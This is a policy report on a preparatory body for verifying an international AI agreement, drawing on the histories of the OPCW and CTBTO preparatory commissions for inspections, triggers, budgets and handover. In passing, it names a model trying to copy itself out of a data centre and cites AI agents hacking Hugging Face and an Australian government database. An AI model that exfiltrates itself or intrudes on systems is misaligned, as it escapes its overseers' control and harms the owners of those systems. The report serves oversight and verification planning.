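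Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. MIRI is more optimistic about counting hardware, largely because it judges whether inspectors know how to count chips rather than whether companies would have to let them. A preparatory body can improve the method by counting chips wherever the owner agrees, but its count will not show how many chips other owners have.

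Of the 24 nuclear verification tools that Krawec examined, one of the most promising for AI is monitoring public information, which needs nobody's consent. Twice a day, an IAEA database collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear technology. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Individual researchers could build a similar database for AI, with shipping records for chips and announcements of new models. This would suit a new body's first months because analysts could do useful work while lawyers negotiated access.

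In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach broadly similar conclusions about whole agreements. They deliberately chose difficult assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve fast, and that even secret military uses may need checking. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. Detecting AI emergencies from computing activity might become possible in the same period. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

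Scher co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two studies with no shared author. Neither report provides a working system. The Oxford scheme needs special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that the states have verified together and can use for confidential checks.

Some engineers have started on smaller versions. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed a common design. The data centre's operator would declare its computations, and devices on the network cables would record traffic. A secure group of computers, able to send very little data out, would then check the records against the declaration. Participants thought small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could be realistic enough to be useful. Cankaya describes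 the field as tiny and short of people and money.

A preparatory body could supply some of both. It also has an advantage over a research group, because the shared data centre has to be in a place that rival governments trust, and an international organisation with immunities is a more plausible owner than a company or a national institute. The data centre will take years to build, so it is a good project to begin early. Work on attached monitors can wait until there are better designs.

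### A trial inspection at a volunteer site

Some problems will appear only when inspectors enter a real data centre. A public research computer would be a sensible first site because it has fewer commercial secrets. A commercial data centre could follow, but its operator would need permission from any customers whose work the inspectors might see.

The host and the body would first sign an agreement on the length of the visit, the areas open to inspectors, confidentiality, damage and publication. Five days would be reasonable for a trial. The chemical weapons commission expected inspections of storage sites to last two to seven days. After signing, the host would declare its chips and a month of computations.

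An outside scenario team, working secretly with one or two of the host's managers, would next plant some discrepancies. It might replace 20 of 2,000 declared chips with dummies, move others to an undeclared room and alter the record of one training run. Without planted discrepancies, a clean report would prove little, because the inspectors might have missed real ones.

On arrival, the inspectors would agree with the host on a workroom and a plan for the first day. The CTBTO trains its inspection leaders to negotiate these points. The host would examine the inspectors' equipment and could insist on devices that cannot transmit data. Inspectors would leave their own phones and laptops outside.

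The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the declared serial numbers. With 20 dummies among 2,000 chips, a sample of 200 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. A sample of 400 raises the chance to 99 per cent but doubles the work. Sampling the declared chips would not reveal those in the undeclared room, so the inspectors would also walk through the building and compare its power use with the declared equipment.

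The inspectors would choose a few computations from the host's records, and the host's engineers would repeat them on an isolated machine inside the building. The machine would report only whether the results matched. If the trial included a model evaluation, the same machine could confirm the model's identity from a digital fingerprint of its weights and release only the scores. Neither the weights nor the training data would leave the site.

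Before the team left, both sides would go through its notes and recordings. The host could mark material as confidential but not delete it. If they disagreed about an item, they could leave it in a sealed container on the site until a neutral reviewer decided. The scenario team would reveal what it had planted only after this review. Independent evaluators would count the faults the inspectors found, the faults they missed and the false alarms, and record how many hours of normal work the host lost.

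In a trial involving two rival countries, the teams could take turns as inspectors and inspected state, which would give both governments a good reason to propose fair rules. The United States and Russia agreed on a pair of test ban exercises in which each country would play each role once.

The agreement should make the body responsible for publishing the result. If the host could veto the report, only successful trials would become public, and other countries would misjudge how well the methods work. The host could have 30 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets and security details, and could attach a reply. The report should always include the success rates, false alarms and costs, if necessary without naming the host. Governments that lent inspectors should not publish their own versions.

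The chemical weapons commission drafted confidentiality and media policies for the future OPCW, including a list of information that the organisation could routinely release, and applied both policies to itself. An AI body could do the same before its first trial, so that the host would know the rules when it volunteered.

The inspectors might also come across a danger, such as a model that is trying to copy itself out of the data centre. The body would have no power to make the host act. The agreement should therefore name a national authority that the inspectors may alert within hours, even if the host objects, and the confidentiality clause should allow this.

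## Planning for an unknown start date

A preparatory body has to be ready by a start date that nobody knows in advance. Its members pay for idle inspectors if it hires too early, and nobody can check whether states are meeting their obligations if it hires too late. The chemical weapons commission handled this by dividing its work into two phases and starting the expensive one only after an outside event.

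### The two-phase trigger

The OPCW Preparatory Commission adopted a two-phase scheme at its fourth session, in autumn 1993. Phase I kept the secretariat running. Phase II covered what the permanent organisation would need immediately after the treaty took effect, including the expensive hiring. According to the commission's final report, Phase II would begin at a "trigger point" and last 180 days, until the treaty took effect. The trigger point was the later of 16 July 1994 and the day the 65th state ratified.

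The July date followed from the treaty, which could not enter into force before January 1995, two years after it opened for signature. Mid-July 1994 was 180 days before that. The commission would therefore not start Phase II before it needed to, however fast governments ratified.

Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, more than 27 months after the earliest date. The Phase II budget took effect the same day without the commission having to meet or vote, so no government could hold up the hiring at that point. The commission had reviewed the budget every year, so the figures were current.

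Even well-informed observers misjudged the date. In December 1995, when 45 states had ratified, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* editorial *Over the Impasse* predicted the 65th ratification in the first half of 1996 and said a new deal in the US Senate had made this even more certain. A secretariat that relied on that forecast would have hired staff at least four months too early.

Waiting for the event before starting Phase II saved a lot of money. Phase II cost Dfl 30.4 million for 180 days. At that rate, starting it in July 1994 would have cost about Dfl 140 million more by October 1996, which exceeds the commission's total spending on Phase I. The real figure would have been lower because some purchases are made only once.

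### What 180 days allowed

In those 180 days the secretariat filled about half of its new posts and began moving its verification division into temporary offices, but it could not finish training any inspectors. Despite three years of preparation, the training course began only after 73 days and continued after the treaty took effect.

Governments needed the time as well. Each had to declare its weapons and relevant chemical plants within 30 days of entry into force. *Over the Impasse* had warned that countries that put off passing national laws and collecting data might miss this deadline. OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) records that only 31 of 87 states declared on time. By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 had declared, many of them incompletely. An AI agreement that required states to declare their chips would probably have the same problem.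 A preparatory body could reduce it by sending out draft forms early and asking governments to practise filling them in.

The commission also didn't know which countries it was preparing for. In September 1996 another editorial in the *Bulletin*, *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, said the United States and Russia would certainly not be among the first 65 states to ratify. They were the only signatories that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles. The US Senate had been about to vote when Robert Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, sent a letter setting conditions that the editorial called deliberately impossible. The White House then asked for a postponement. In Russia, the main obstacle seemed to be the $3.3 billion cost of destroying the stockpile.

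In December the commission asked Kenyon for a report on possible scenarios. The OPCW Preparatory Commission recorded that it also endorsed his proposal for a draft budget with several options, because some delegations doubted the assumptions behind the existing one. Their doubts were justified, since the United States ratified on 25 April 1997, only four days before the treaty took effect, and American sites accounted for 77 per cent of the days inspectors worked that year. If the Senate had refused, the OPCW would have had far too many inspectors. An AI body should likewise plan for different possible members as well as different start dates.

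The fixed date seems to have changed some governments' behaviour. Twenty states ratified in the about 11 months before the trigger, and another twenty ratified in less than half that time, between mid-December 1996 and the end of April 1997. American officials used the deadline to press the Senate. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) quotes a State Department spokesman's warning that a country that ratified late would have to abide by decisions made without it, while one that ratified promptly was assured a seat on the executive council. The head of the US arms control agency added that trade restrictions could cost American chemical companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

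Despite the deadline, Russia postponed its ratification at the last moment, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), and joined only later that year.

### Forty-four named states

The test ban treaty has the same 180-day countdown, but nobody can predict when the countdown will start because all 44 named states must ratify first, and nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the current list.

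| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

The countdown to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's entry into force starts only when 44 specified states have all ratified it, so ratifications by other states don't bring it closer. According to a CTBTO background paper, 76 states had ratified by July 2001, including 31 of the 44. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, but that includes only 35 of the 44.

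Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. Kommersant reports that it later revoked its ratification to match the position of the United States, which had said during Donald Trump's first presidency that it would not seek to ratify. Russia remains a signatory. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain its reasons to the other parties. The founders of a new treaty may overlook the risk that, during a long wait for it to enter into force, governments can revoke ratifications that do not yet bind them.

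If the treaty is delayed, states that have ratified it can hold a conference to agree on ways to speed up the process, and they have done so every two years since 1999. But the conference decides by consensus and cannot drop a state from the list.

The negotiators included the list because a test ban that left out the countries most likely to test would achieve little. The chemical weapons formula carried the opposite risk and nearly brought the treaty into force without either of the two declared possessors. An AI agreement could combine the two approaches by requiring ratification by named states with leading developers for the first three years, then letting the states that had ratified bring it into force among themselves. The named states would have a strong position at the start, but none could block the others for thirty years.

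### Thirty years as an interim body

The commission has gained practical standing over the years without any growth in its legal mandate, partly because it found other uses for its data. According to the CTBTO, it has agreements to send data to national tsunami warning centres in near-real time, and it belongs to the committee that coordinates international organisations' responses to nuclear emergencies. These services give members a reason to fund it that does not depend on the treaty.

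The limits of the mandate become obvious when one government accuses another of cheating. The United States has accused China and Russia of secret tests, which both deny. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes the alleged tests as very low-yield explosions, which he notes might go undetected (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). He adds that the treaty would allow on-site inspections if it were in force.

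Kimball therefore wants the nuclear powers to take voluntary measures. He cites a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Kimball's association and other groups had suggested something similar in 2005, but some states dismissed it as premature. Agreement would have been easier to reach then, before anyone had made an accusation. The United States and China could agree on comparable visits to each other's data centres without waiting for an AI treaty, and they should settle the terms before they need them.

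### The case for starting early

The strongest reason to start early is that some work takes longer than 180 days. The test ban commission began work on its monitoring stations in the second half of 1997. It had certified 12 by mid-2001 and 293 by the end of 2025. If its members had waited for the last of the 44 ratifications, they would have had almost no monitoring system on the day the treaty took effect.

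Early work can also show doubtful governments that verification is possible. When the US Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, opponents argued that other countries could cheat without being caught, and the commission had very little evidence to show them. It now has much more. Floyd (2026) writes that the commission's system has detected every test North Korea has declared. He also told Kommersant that it can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, half the original target of 1,000 tons.

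This evidence has not persuaded the Senate. It weakens one argument against the treaty, but it does not settle the dispute over very small tests, and a government may have other reasons to keep the option of testing. A successful trial inspection by an AI body would probably have a similarly limited effect. It may win over governments whose real worry is feasibility, but probably not those that don't want limits on their own developers.

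Finally, political opportunities can appear quickly. The US Senate dropped its vote on the chemical weapons treaty in September 1996 and approved the treaty seven months later. Inspectors began monitoring the destruction of American weapons on 1 August 1997, just over three months after the United States ratified. They could start that soon only because they had begun training while it was still uncertain whether the United States would ratify.

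### The case for waiting

Johnson reports that in November 1996 a senior American official feared that the failure of the test ban commission's first session would send "terrible signals" to India. But some delegates had asked what the hurry was, and they were right that the treaty was years from entering into force. Judging by its yearly budgets, the commission has since cost its members roughly $3 billion, and the treaty is no closer to entering into force than it was ten years ago.

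The members did get a working monitoring system for that money, and they use it every day. Spending before a treaty is easiest to defend when the work would be worth having even without one. That is true of testing AI models, because governments can use the results immediately, but not of employing a large staff of data centre inspectors who have no right to enter a data centre. The chemical weapons commission divided its two phases in much the same way.

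A harder objection is that an interim service weakens the pressure to ratify. All 188 signatories of the test ban treaty can receive its monitoring data, whether or not they have ratified, and Russia kept its access when it revoked its ratification. Governments that already have the benefits may see little reason to accept the obligations. But Russia said it was matching the United States, and the loss of seismic data probably would not have changed its decision. In the chemical weapons case, the pressure to ratify came from a fixed date, trade restrictions and seats on the council, all of which can be combined with an interim service.

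An AI body could reserve some benefits, such as council seats and its most detailed reports, for states that ratify within two years. It should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since a dangerous model can do damage in any country.

Some governments that expect to join late also favor waiting, because the first members would otherwise write the rules without them, as the American spokesman warned in 1996. A preparatory commission open to every signatory addresses this concern fairly well, because a government can help draft rules for years before it ratifies. It would work less well for AI if a coalition of twenty countries started without the United States and China. Such a coalition should call its rules provisional and reopen them when a country with leading developers joins.

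The last worry is that the methods will be out of date before anyone uses them. The test ban commission has had to replace ageing stations for a treaty that has never entered into force. But its system also became twice as sensitive as planned, partly because people were running and improving it. Methods tend to improve with regular use and become outdated without it. That difference could be decisive for AI, though it is tolerable for a test ban.

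### What changes with AI

An explosion sends the same kind of waves through rock today as it did in 1996, so the test ban commission could tolerate a delay of a few months at the start. But *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* estimates that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The 27 months between the chemical weapons commission's earliest date and its actual trigger would cover at least one such change and possibly four. At the fast end of the estimate, even the 180-day countdown is as long as one generation of models.

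The speed at which AI models change is a reason to put more into the first phase than the chemical weapons commission did. Testers need to work continuously, even in a small team, because they would lose touch with current models if they waited for a trigger. That speed is also a reason not to buy much specialised equipment early. A contract with a developer, a secure building or a format for logs may stay useful for many years, but a benchmark may last only a few months. The body should therefore invest in the long-lasting items first and keep the budget for tests flexible.

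AI can also shorten some of the preparation. Floyd says it already helps his analysts pick out weak signals from background noise. An AI body could use it to write test software or compare a data centre's records with its declarations. It will do much less to speed up a parliament's approval of a treaty or a host government's negotiations over immunities. Those steps should therefore start first, although they are the easiest to postpone.

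### Triggers for an AI body

The great advantage of the chemical weapons trigger was that nobody could dispute whether it had happened. The possible triggers for an AI body vary widely in how open to dispute they are.

| Trigger | What it could start | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ratifications | Hiring and training inspectors | Public and easy to verify | Says little about how dangerous AI has become |
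| Capability threshold | More testers and computing power | Follows the technology | Testers may disagree or see the model too late |
| Serious incident | Emergency work paid from a reserve | Governments are willing to act | Leaves no time to prepare |
| Review date | A decision on staff and programme | Certain to arrive | May come too early or too late |

Ratifications are the best trigger for inspection preparations, because only a treaty can give inspectors a right of access. But the body should start preparing before the last ratification it needs. If the chemical weapons commission had tied its training course to the 45th ratification, it would have had about 16 months instead of six. Starting only the training early would have cost much less than starting the whole of Phase II early.

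A capability threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the preparation it starts. Suppose members consider a model dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert a certain number of hours, and suppose that number doubles at a steady rate. The right threshold is then:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

With a danger level of 40 hours, the formula gives these thresholds:

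| Doubling time | Six months to prepare | Twelve months to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 8 months | 24 hours | 14 hours |

The numbers are only an illustration, and real progress is less regular, but they show the problem with slow preparation. A body that needs a year to prepare and faces rapid progress would have to act when models reached an eighth of the dangerous level, which many governments would find premature. Testers may also not see a model until months after its developer has started using it internally, so the threshold for acting needs to be lower still.

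Members will be tempted to dispute a result that obliges them to pay. They could avoid some of these disputes by naming the test in advance and having three institutes run it independently. If two of the institutes found that a model had passed the threshold, the extra budget would become available automatically unless members blocked it by a two-thirds vote.

Incidents are harder to define. Founders could test a proposed definition on two known cases, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into an Australian government database. If they can't agree on whether each case would have counted, the definition is too vague. They could also require two governments to confirm an incident, at least one of them from outside the developer's country, so that a government could not protect its own company by calling the event minor.

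When an incident happens, a body is better off releasing money that its members have already paid in and calling up experts who have already agreed to help. If it started recruiting then, new staff would arrive months later.

A review date is the hardest trigger to avoid, because it would oblige members to reconsider the body's size, say every 12 months, even if nothing had happened. It works best as a backstop. The chemical weapons commission waited for the later of a date and an event, which protected its members from paying too soon. An AI body should add testers when the capability threshold is reached or 18 months after its foundation, whichever comes first. For inspectors, it could keep the more cautious chemical weapons rule.

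### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause closes a body, or ends one of its rules, on a set date unless the members renew it. It would reassure governments that fear paying for the body indefinitely while they wait for a treaty that never comes. It might also reassure those that suspect a temporary testing body will become a permanent regulator.

The test ban commission has no clause requiring its members to vote on renewing it. With a ten-year limit, they would have voted in November 2006, six weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test, and would probably have renewed it. In a quieter year they might not have, even though monitoring would have been just as necessary.

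The voting rule for renewal matters more than the length of the term. If renewal needs consensus, any single member can close the body by doing nothing, or demand a senior post in exchange for its agreement. If the body continues unless everyone agrees to close it, the clause has almost no effect. Renewal by two thirds of the members is a reasonable compromise.

A fixed end date also makes hiring difficult. If a body has a five-year life and offers three-year contracts, after the second year it can no longer promise anyone a full contract. A rolling term would avoid this. The body would always have three years left, and each year the members would vote on whether to add another. If they voted no, the staff would have three years to finish their work and find other jobs.

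Shorter limits make sense for the parts of the work that go out of date fastest. Each test could lapse after 12 months unless a technical committee approved it again, and the founders' provisional rules could lapse after two or three years. The body could also stop training inspectors and spend the money on evaluation if governments had not begun to negotiate a treaty within four years.

Closing a body also costs money, and members who have just voted to close it will be reluctant to provide more. The founders should set aside enough at the start to end the leases, compensate the staff, and return or destroy any confidential models and test results.

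## Handing over to the permanent organisation

A successful preparatory body has to hand everything it has built to a new organisation and then close. The chemical weapons commission did most of this in less than four weeks, though its accounts did not close until the following year. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, the first Conference of the States Parties opened in The Hague on 6 May, and the commission lasted until the Conference ended later that month.

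### What changed hands

The commission's final report presented its recommendations to the Conference and listed the issues it had failed to settle. A separate protocol, whose text is in OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997), transferred all the commission's assets, including intellectual property, and all its debts to the OPCW. The donors' original terms continued to apply to gifts after the transfer.

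The commission had signed all its contracts knowing that it would dissolve. Where feasible, a contract allowed the OPCW to take it over but did not require it to. This was one-sided, but it spared the new organisation from paying for things it didn't need.

The commission's staff had no right to a job at the OPCW. The director-general decided whom to appoint, and the OPCW recognised the benefits those people had already earned. They could also transfer their provident fund savings if the OPCW set up its own fund. But only citizens of member states could work at the OPCW, so in notes to its first budget the OPCW (1997) assumed that it would have to replace 50 headquarters staff from countries that had not ratified the convention. That was more than a quarter of the 175 people the commission employed in April.

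The OPCW also needed immunities from its first day, but only the Conference could approve its agreement with the host country. The commission therefore asked the Dutch government to apply the draft agreement provisionally from 29 April. The commission's own approval of the draft had become final when no delegation objected by 10 January. Like the automatic renewal of Kenyon's contract, this procedure forced any government that disagreed to object openly.

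A liquidator closed the accounts. His job was to collect debts, pay bills, keep a reserve for late claims and return members' advances, while keeping the commission's books separate from the OPCW's. Kenyon began this work and continued until his contract ran out. On 3 December the director-general appointed Andreas Koet, the head of accounting at the Dutch finance ministry, whose services the Dutch government provided for free. By the end of 1997 members had paid 96 per cent of what the commission had charged them since 1993, up from about 87 per cent in mid-April.

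### Who lost their vote

Any signatory could help prepare the OPCW, but only states bound by the treaty could take decisions in it. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997), 80 states could vote at that session. Another 33 had signed but not ratified, so they could speak but not vote. Cuba, Singapore and Turkey couldn't vote either, because they had ratified too late for the treaty to bind them by then.

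This excluded some of the countries that had led the preparations. Four of the commission's nine chairmen came from states without a vote (Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and Russia). All three chairmen of Working Group A, which had prepared the budget and staff rules, also came from states without a vote (Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela).

*Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) describes the resulting argument. Russia, Pakistan and Iran, apparently with Chinese support, wanted the right to attend and speak at every meeting. They failed, but the Conference several times interrupted its committee work for a plenary session so that signatories could give their views. The United States led the states that wanted a visible difference between members and non-members. That difference also gave governments a reason to ratify.

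Governments that then joined were not excluded for long. Twenty of the 41 seats on the first executive council had terms of only one year. When the Conference filled them again in December 1997, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela won seats. Short first terms like these would suit an AI organisation that has to start without one of the leading AI countries.

### What the Conference adopted

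The Conference took more than 75 decisions, and Kelle reports that it approved the vast majority of the commission's drafts unchanged. Adoption depended on how firmly the commission had agreed on a text. The Conference adopted drafts that the full commission had recommended, but took no decision on several that a working group had only noted or endorsed, such as guidelines for inspecting storage sites.

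| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adopted on the commission's recommendation | Financial regulations, headquarters agreement, confidentiality policy, safety rules |
| Unresolved in the commission, settled at the Conference | Rules of procedure, first budget, list of approved equipment |
| Settled for the time being | Interim staff regulations |
| Still open afterwards | Model agreements with weapons sites, guidelines for challenge inspections |

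Governments reopened little of what they had formally agreed. Chile thought the text on chemical weapons buried on land or dumped at sea contradicted the law of the sea, but it recorded a reservation instead of blocking the decision.

The equipment list was the hardest technical question. Without an agreed list, an inspected state could have rejected any instrument. India wanted all the equipment to be commercially available to members. On the last day it accepted a compromise under which every member may familiarise itself with the equipment beforehand, and may refuse its use if it feels it was denied that right. The commission had failed to agree on a list in four years of talks, so the pressure of a treaty already in force probably helped.

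Members also argued about who would pay for inspecting the destruction of chemical weapons. The United States wanted the OPCW to pay most of the cost first and claim it back later, which would have raised everyone's dues. The United States eventually agreed to pay, from the outset, the costs that were unquestionably related to its own stockpile. The Conference assigned the 24 unresolved issues to "facilitators" rather than to a new committee. Each facilitator would consult governments on particular issues and give signatories a reasonable chance to comment.

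### Bustani and the first budget

The Conference could appoint a director-general only on the executive council's recommendation, and governments took a week to agree on the council's members. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, therefore did not take office until 13 May, two weeks after the treaty took effect. His appointment kept the 1993 promise that the first director-general would come from a developing country.

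The new head's rank caused more trouble than his nationality. Kelle writes that his contract apparently made him the equivalent of a UN under-secretary-general, and that nobody had consulted the members. Some influential states had expected the lower rank of assistant secretary-general, the level at which Kenyon had been paid. A small group led by a Western delegation resisted the higher rank until the early hours of the last day. This held up the budget, because the grades of the deputy and the directors depended on his. The founders of an AI body could avoid such a dispute by fixing the head's grade before they discuss candidates.

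Bustani also reorganised the top of the secretariat. He gave the inspectors their own division, separate from the one that handled declarations and verification policy, and turned the legal division into an adviser's office. His proposal to give Western countries three of the nine top posts, and Latin America and Eastern Europe one each, was less controversial than his own rank.

The commission had never agreed on a budget for the new organisation, so the council worked from a draft by Kenyon. The figures come from OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997).

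| | 1997 (eight months) | 1998 (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 405 | 476 |
| Posts in verification and inspection | 239 | 310 |
| Total budget (Dfl million) | 88.9 | 160.5 |
| Verification costs (Dfl million) | 56.8 | 116.8 |

The proposed budget was almost double the first one, which covered only eight months, so monthly spending would have risen by about 20 per cent. The 71 extra posts were for inspectors from the second training course. In December members approved only Dfl 140.8 million for 1998. The staff forecast was more accurate, since 476 people held fixed-term posts by November 1998.

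### Which later troubles began before 1997

The OPCW left Dfl 36.1 million, or 41 per cent, of its first budget unspent. It traced part of this surplus to the preparatory years, when members never agreed on basic assumptions about verification and had no figures from past inspections to draw on. The rest arose later, because members paid their dues late and the OPCW then had too few recruitment and procurement staff to spend the money before the end of the year.

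Despite this surplus on paper, the organisation was short of cash from May to August 1997. It had to set aside about Dfl 11 million for obligations inherited from the commission, while salaries, rent and other fixed costs came to Dfl 5 million a month. The Conference had created a reserve of Dfl 10 million for such gaps, but that money also had to come from members who were slow to pay. A new AI organisation would need to collect the money for its reserve before the handover.

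The OPCW also inherited problems with the commission's computer system, which was supposed to process declarations electronically. Experts from five countries audited the system and recommended improvements, and the OPCW decided not to load any declarations until it had made those improvements. Feakes reports that staff had to handle more than 24,000 pages on paper in the first 18 months, under complicated secrecy rules that the commission had drafted. The commission could have foreseen that the system needed a full audit, but it could hardly have predicted how many pages governments would mark as secret. An AI body will have confidential company material from its first tests, so it can have its system audited years before a successor depends on it.

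Feakes also thinks that the executive council micromanaged the secretariat, and that some of the causes go back to the commission. That is plausible, because many delegates had spent four years writing the rules. Producing a draft budget for 1999 took hours of informal talks and an extra council meeting, and many passages were still disputed.

By 2002 the OPCW's problem was a shortage of money. *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a deficit of more than $2.8 million for 2000 and warned that the 2002 deficit could exceed $5.2 million. In 2001 the OPCW completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned. The auditors relied largely on documents because the OPCW and the US State Department had limited their access.

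Some of the causes they found were old. Sixteen states had paid nothing since before 1997, but together they owed only $781,883, against an annual budget of $54 million. Five years after the commission failed to settle the staff regulations, members still had not agreed on when the seven-year limit on employment began.

The larger causes came later. From 1997 to 2001 the OPCW expected $23.5 million in repayments for inspections at weapons sites but sent bills for only $15.1 million, mainly because the countries destroying weapons worked more slowly than planned. The United States and Russia often paid these bills years late. The OPCW also regraded its staff in 1999 and then budgeted too little for their salaries, which it calculated in dollars and paid in euros. By 2002 the OPCW could no longer blame a lack of experience, because its auditor had been calling for more realistic budgets since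 1998.

### What an AI body could pass on

The chemical weapons commission had bought or written most of what it handed over. After a few years, much of what an AI evaluation body holds will be information that companies chose to share about themselves when the body had no power over them. A successor that verifies treaty compliance is a different recipient, even if it has the same staff and building.

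Suppose a developer lets the body test an unreleased model in 2027, and the testers find that it can help someone attack a power grid. If a treaty bans such models in 2030, the new inspectors will want that result. But a developer that expects this may refuse the 2027 test, and the body would then lose a warning it needs at the time for the sake of evidence it may never use. The agreement should therefore forbid the successor from using old results as proof that a company has broken the treaty, so that inspectors would have to collect new evidence under their own powers.

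This protection can't be complete. Testers who move to the successor will remember where a model was weak, and nobody could enforce a promise to disregard what they know. It would also make no sense to stop them from checking whether the developer has fixed the weakness. The agreement should explicitly allow the successor to use old results to decide what to test, although some companies will dislike that.

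| What the body holds | Can it pass to a successor? | What to write in at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and manuals written by staff | Yes | The body owns them, even if the author was on loan |
| Donated software and data | Yes, on the donor's terms | Permission to use them for verification |
| Confidential test results | Yes, for limited uses | No use as evidence against the company |
| Access to a company's models | Only with the company's agreement | Conditions for an automatic transfer |
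| Model weights and trade secrets | No, unless the company agrees again | A date for their return or deletion |
| Duties of secrecy | Yes, always | No end date, a named court and a source of compensation |

Access agreements are the hardest to transfer. The commission's suppliers could let an unknown successor take over a contract because they would still get paid. But a developer cannot tell which countries will belong to the successor, and an American company might accept a body of twenty countries but not the same body after China had joined. A developer could agree in advance to a transfer if the successor has equally good security, withholds raw results from government delegates, and separates its voluntary testing from its inspections. If the successor fails one of these conditions, the old terms could continue for six months while it negotiates with the developer, so that testing doesn't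 stop at the handover.

These agreements would still be useful after a treaty gave inspectors a right of access, because that right would not cover companies in countries that had not joined it.

Secrecy rules have to bind everyone who has seen the material, including staff who don't get a job with the successor, experts on short contracts and the liquidator. Governments are harder to bind. Almost half of the chemical weapons commission's members had not ratified the treaty when it took effect. An AI body in that position would have to ask many of its members to return documents if it had sent confidential results to all of them. It should instead keep such results in its own offices and let delegates read them there.

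A company whose secrets leak also needs to know whom to claim against if the body that made the promise no longer exists. The 1997 protocol handles this well by passing all liabilities to the successor, but the commission never settled how much compensation a victim could receive. One leaked model could cost its developer more than an evaluation body's whole annual budget, so the first agreements should set a maximum payment and have members guarantee or insure it.

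The protocol's title mentions the transfer of records, but none of its seven articles sets separate rules for them. The commission could manage without such rules because states did not have to declare anything until the treaty was in force. An AI body's records will be the most sensitive thing it owns, and some of the people who made promises about them will have left by the handover. From its first test, the body should therefore keep a register of who supplied each item, who may see it, what they may use it for and whether it can pass to a successor.

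## A worked two-year plan for an AI evaluation body

Suppose about twenty states set up a body to test AI models. The United States and China are not members, and the body has no right of access to any company's systems. The illustrative plan below covers the body's first two years. Every amount without a named source is an assumption that real founders would replace with their own.

### What national institutes cost

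Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, puts annual funding at $15 million for the US government's testing centre and almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The British figure matches the £66 million per financial year that AISI reports, which is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound.

Sources give different figures for the budget of CAISI, the American centre. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11.0 million, with a request of $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The Washington think tank IFP gets $15 million by adding a $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over two years. The choice of figure also explains why two press comparisons with Britain differ. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center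 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) uses $10 million and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain has almost six times as much money, which fits $15 million, and more than three times the staff.

| Institute or estimate | Money per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | $10–11 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Testing, research and standards |
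| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | Faster testing, including of Chinese models |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | Every related task in the government's AI plan |
| AISI | About $88 million | More than 100 technical staff, other staff, research and grants |

Congress has not settled on an amount either. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill before the House would give the centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

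Neither institute publishes a price per evaluation, but the American figures give an upper limit. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Three years of appropriations and the whole loan come to $40 million, so the average evaluation cost less than $1 million even if all the money went to evaluations.

### Assumptions and calendar

The founders create the body by resolution and borrow the UN's staff and financial rules. The other assumptions are:

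- The members together pay 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget.
- The body tests open-weight models, and closed models whose developers agree.
- The host provides a furnished building for free, in a city about as expensive as Bonn.
- New staff start at the beginning of a quarter and stay. The body reimburses governments for people on loan, so they cost the same as employees.
- Prices are in 2026 dollars, with the euro at $1.15. UN pay stays as it is, although FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* reports proposed changes from July 2027.
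- "The mandate" is a treaty that gives the body a right of access. Its members hope it will take effect at the end of the second year.

| Quarter | Main steps | Testers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Founding meeting, appointment of the head, first bills to members | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Interim rules on secrets and conflicts of interest, first testers | 4 | 8 |
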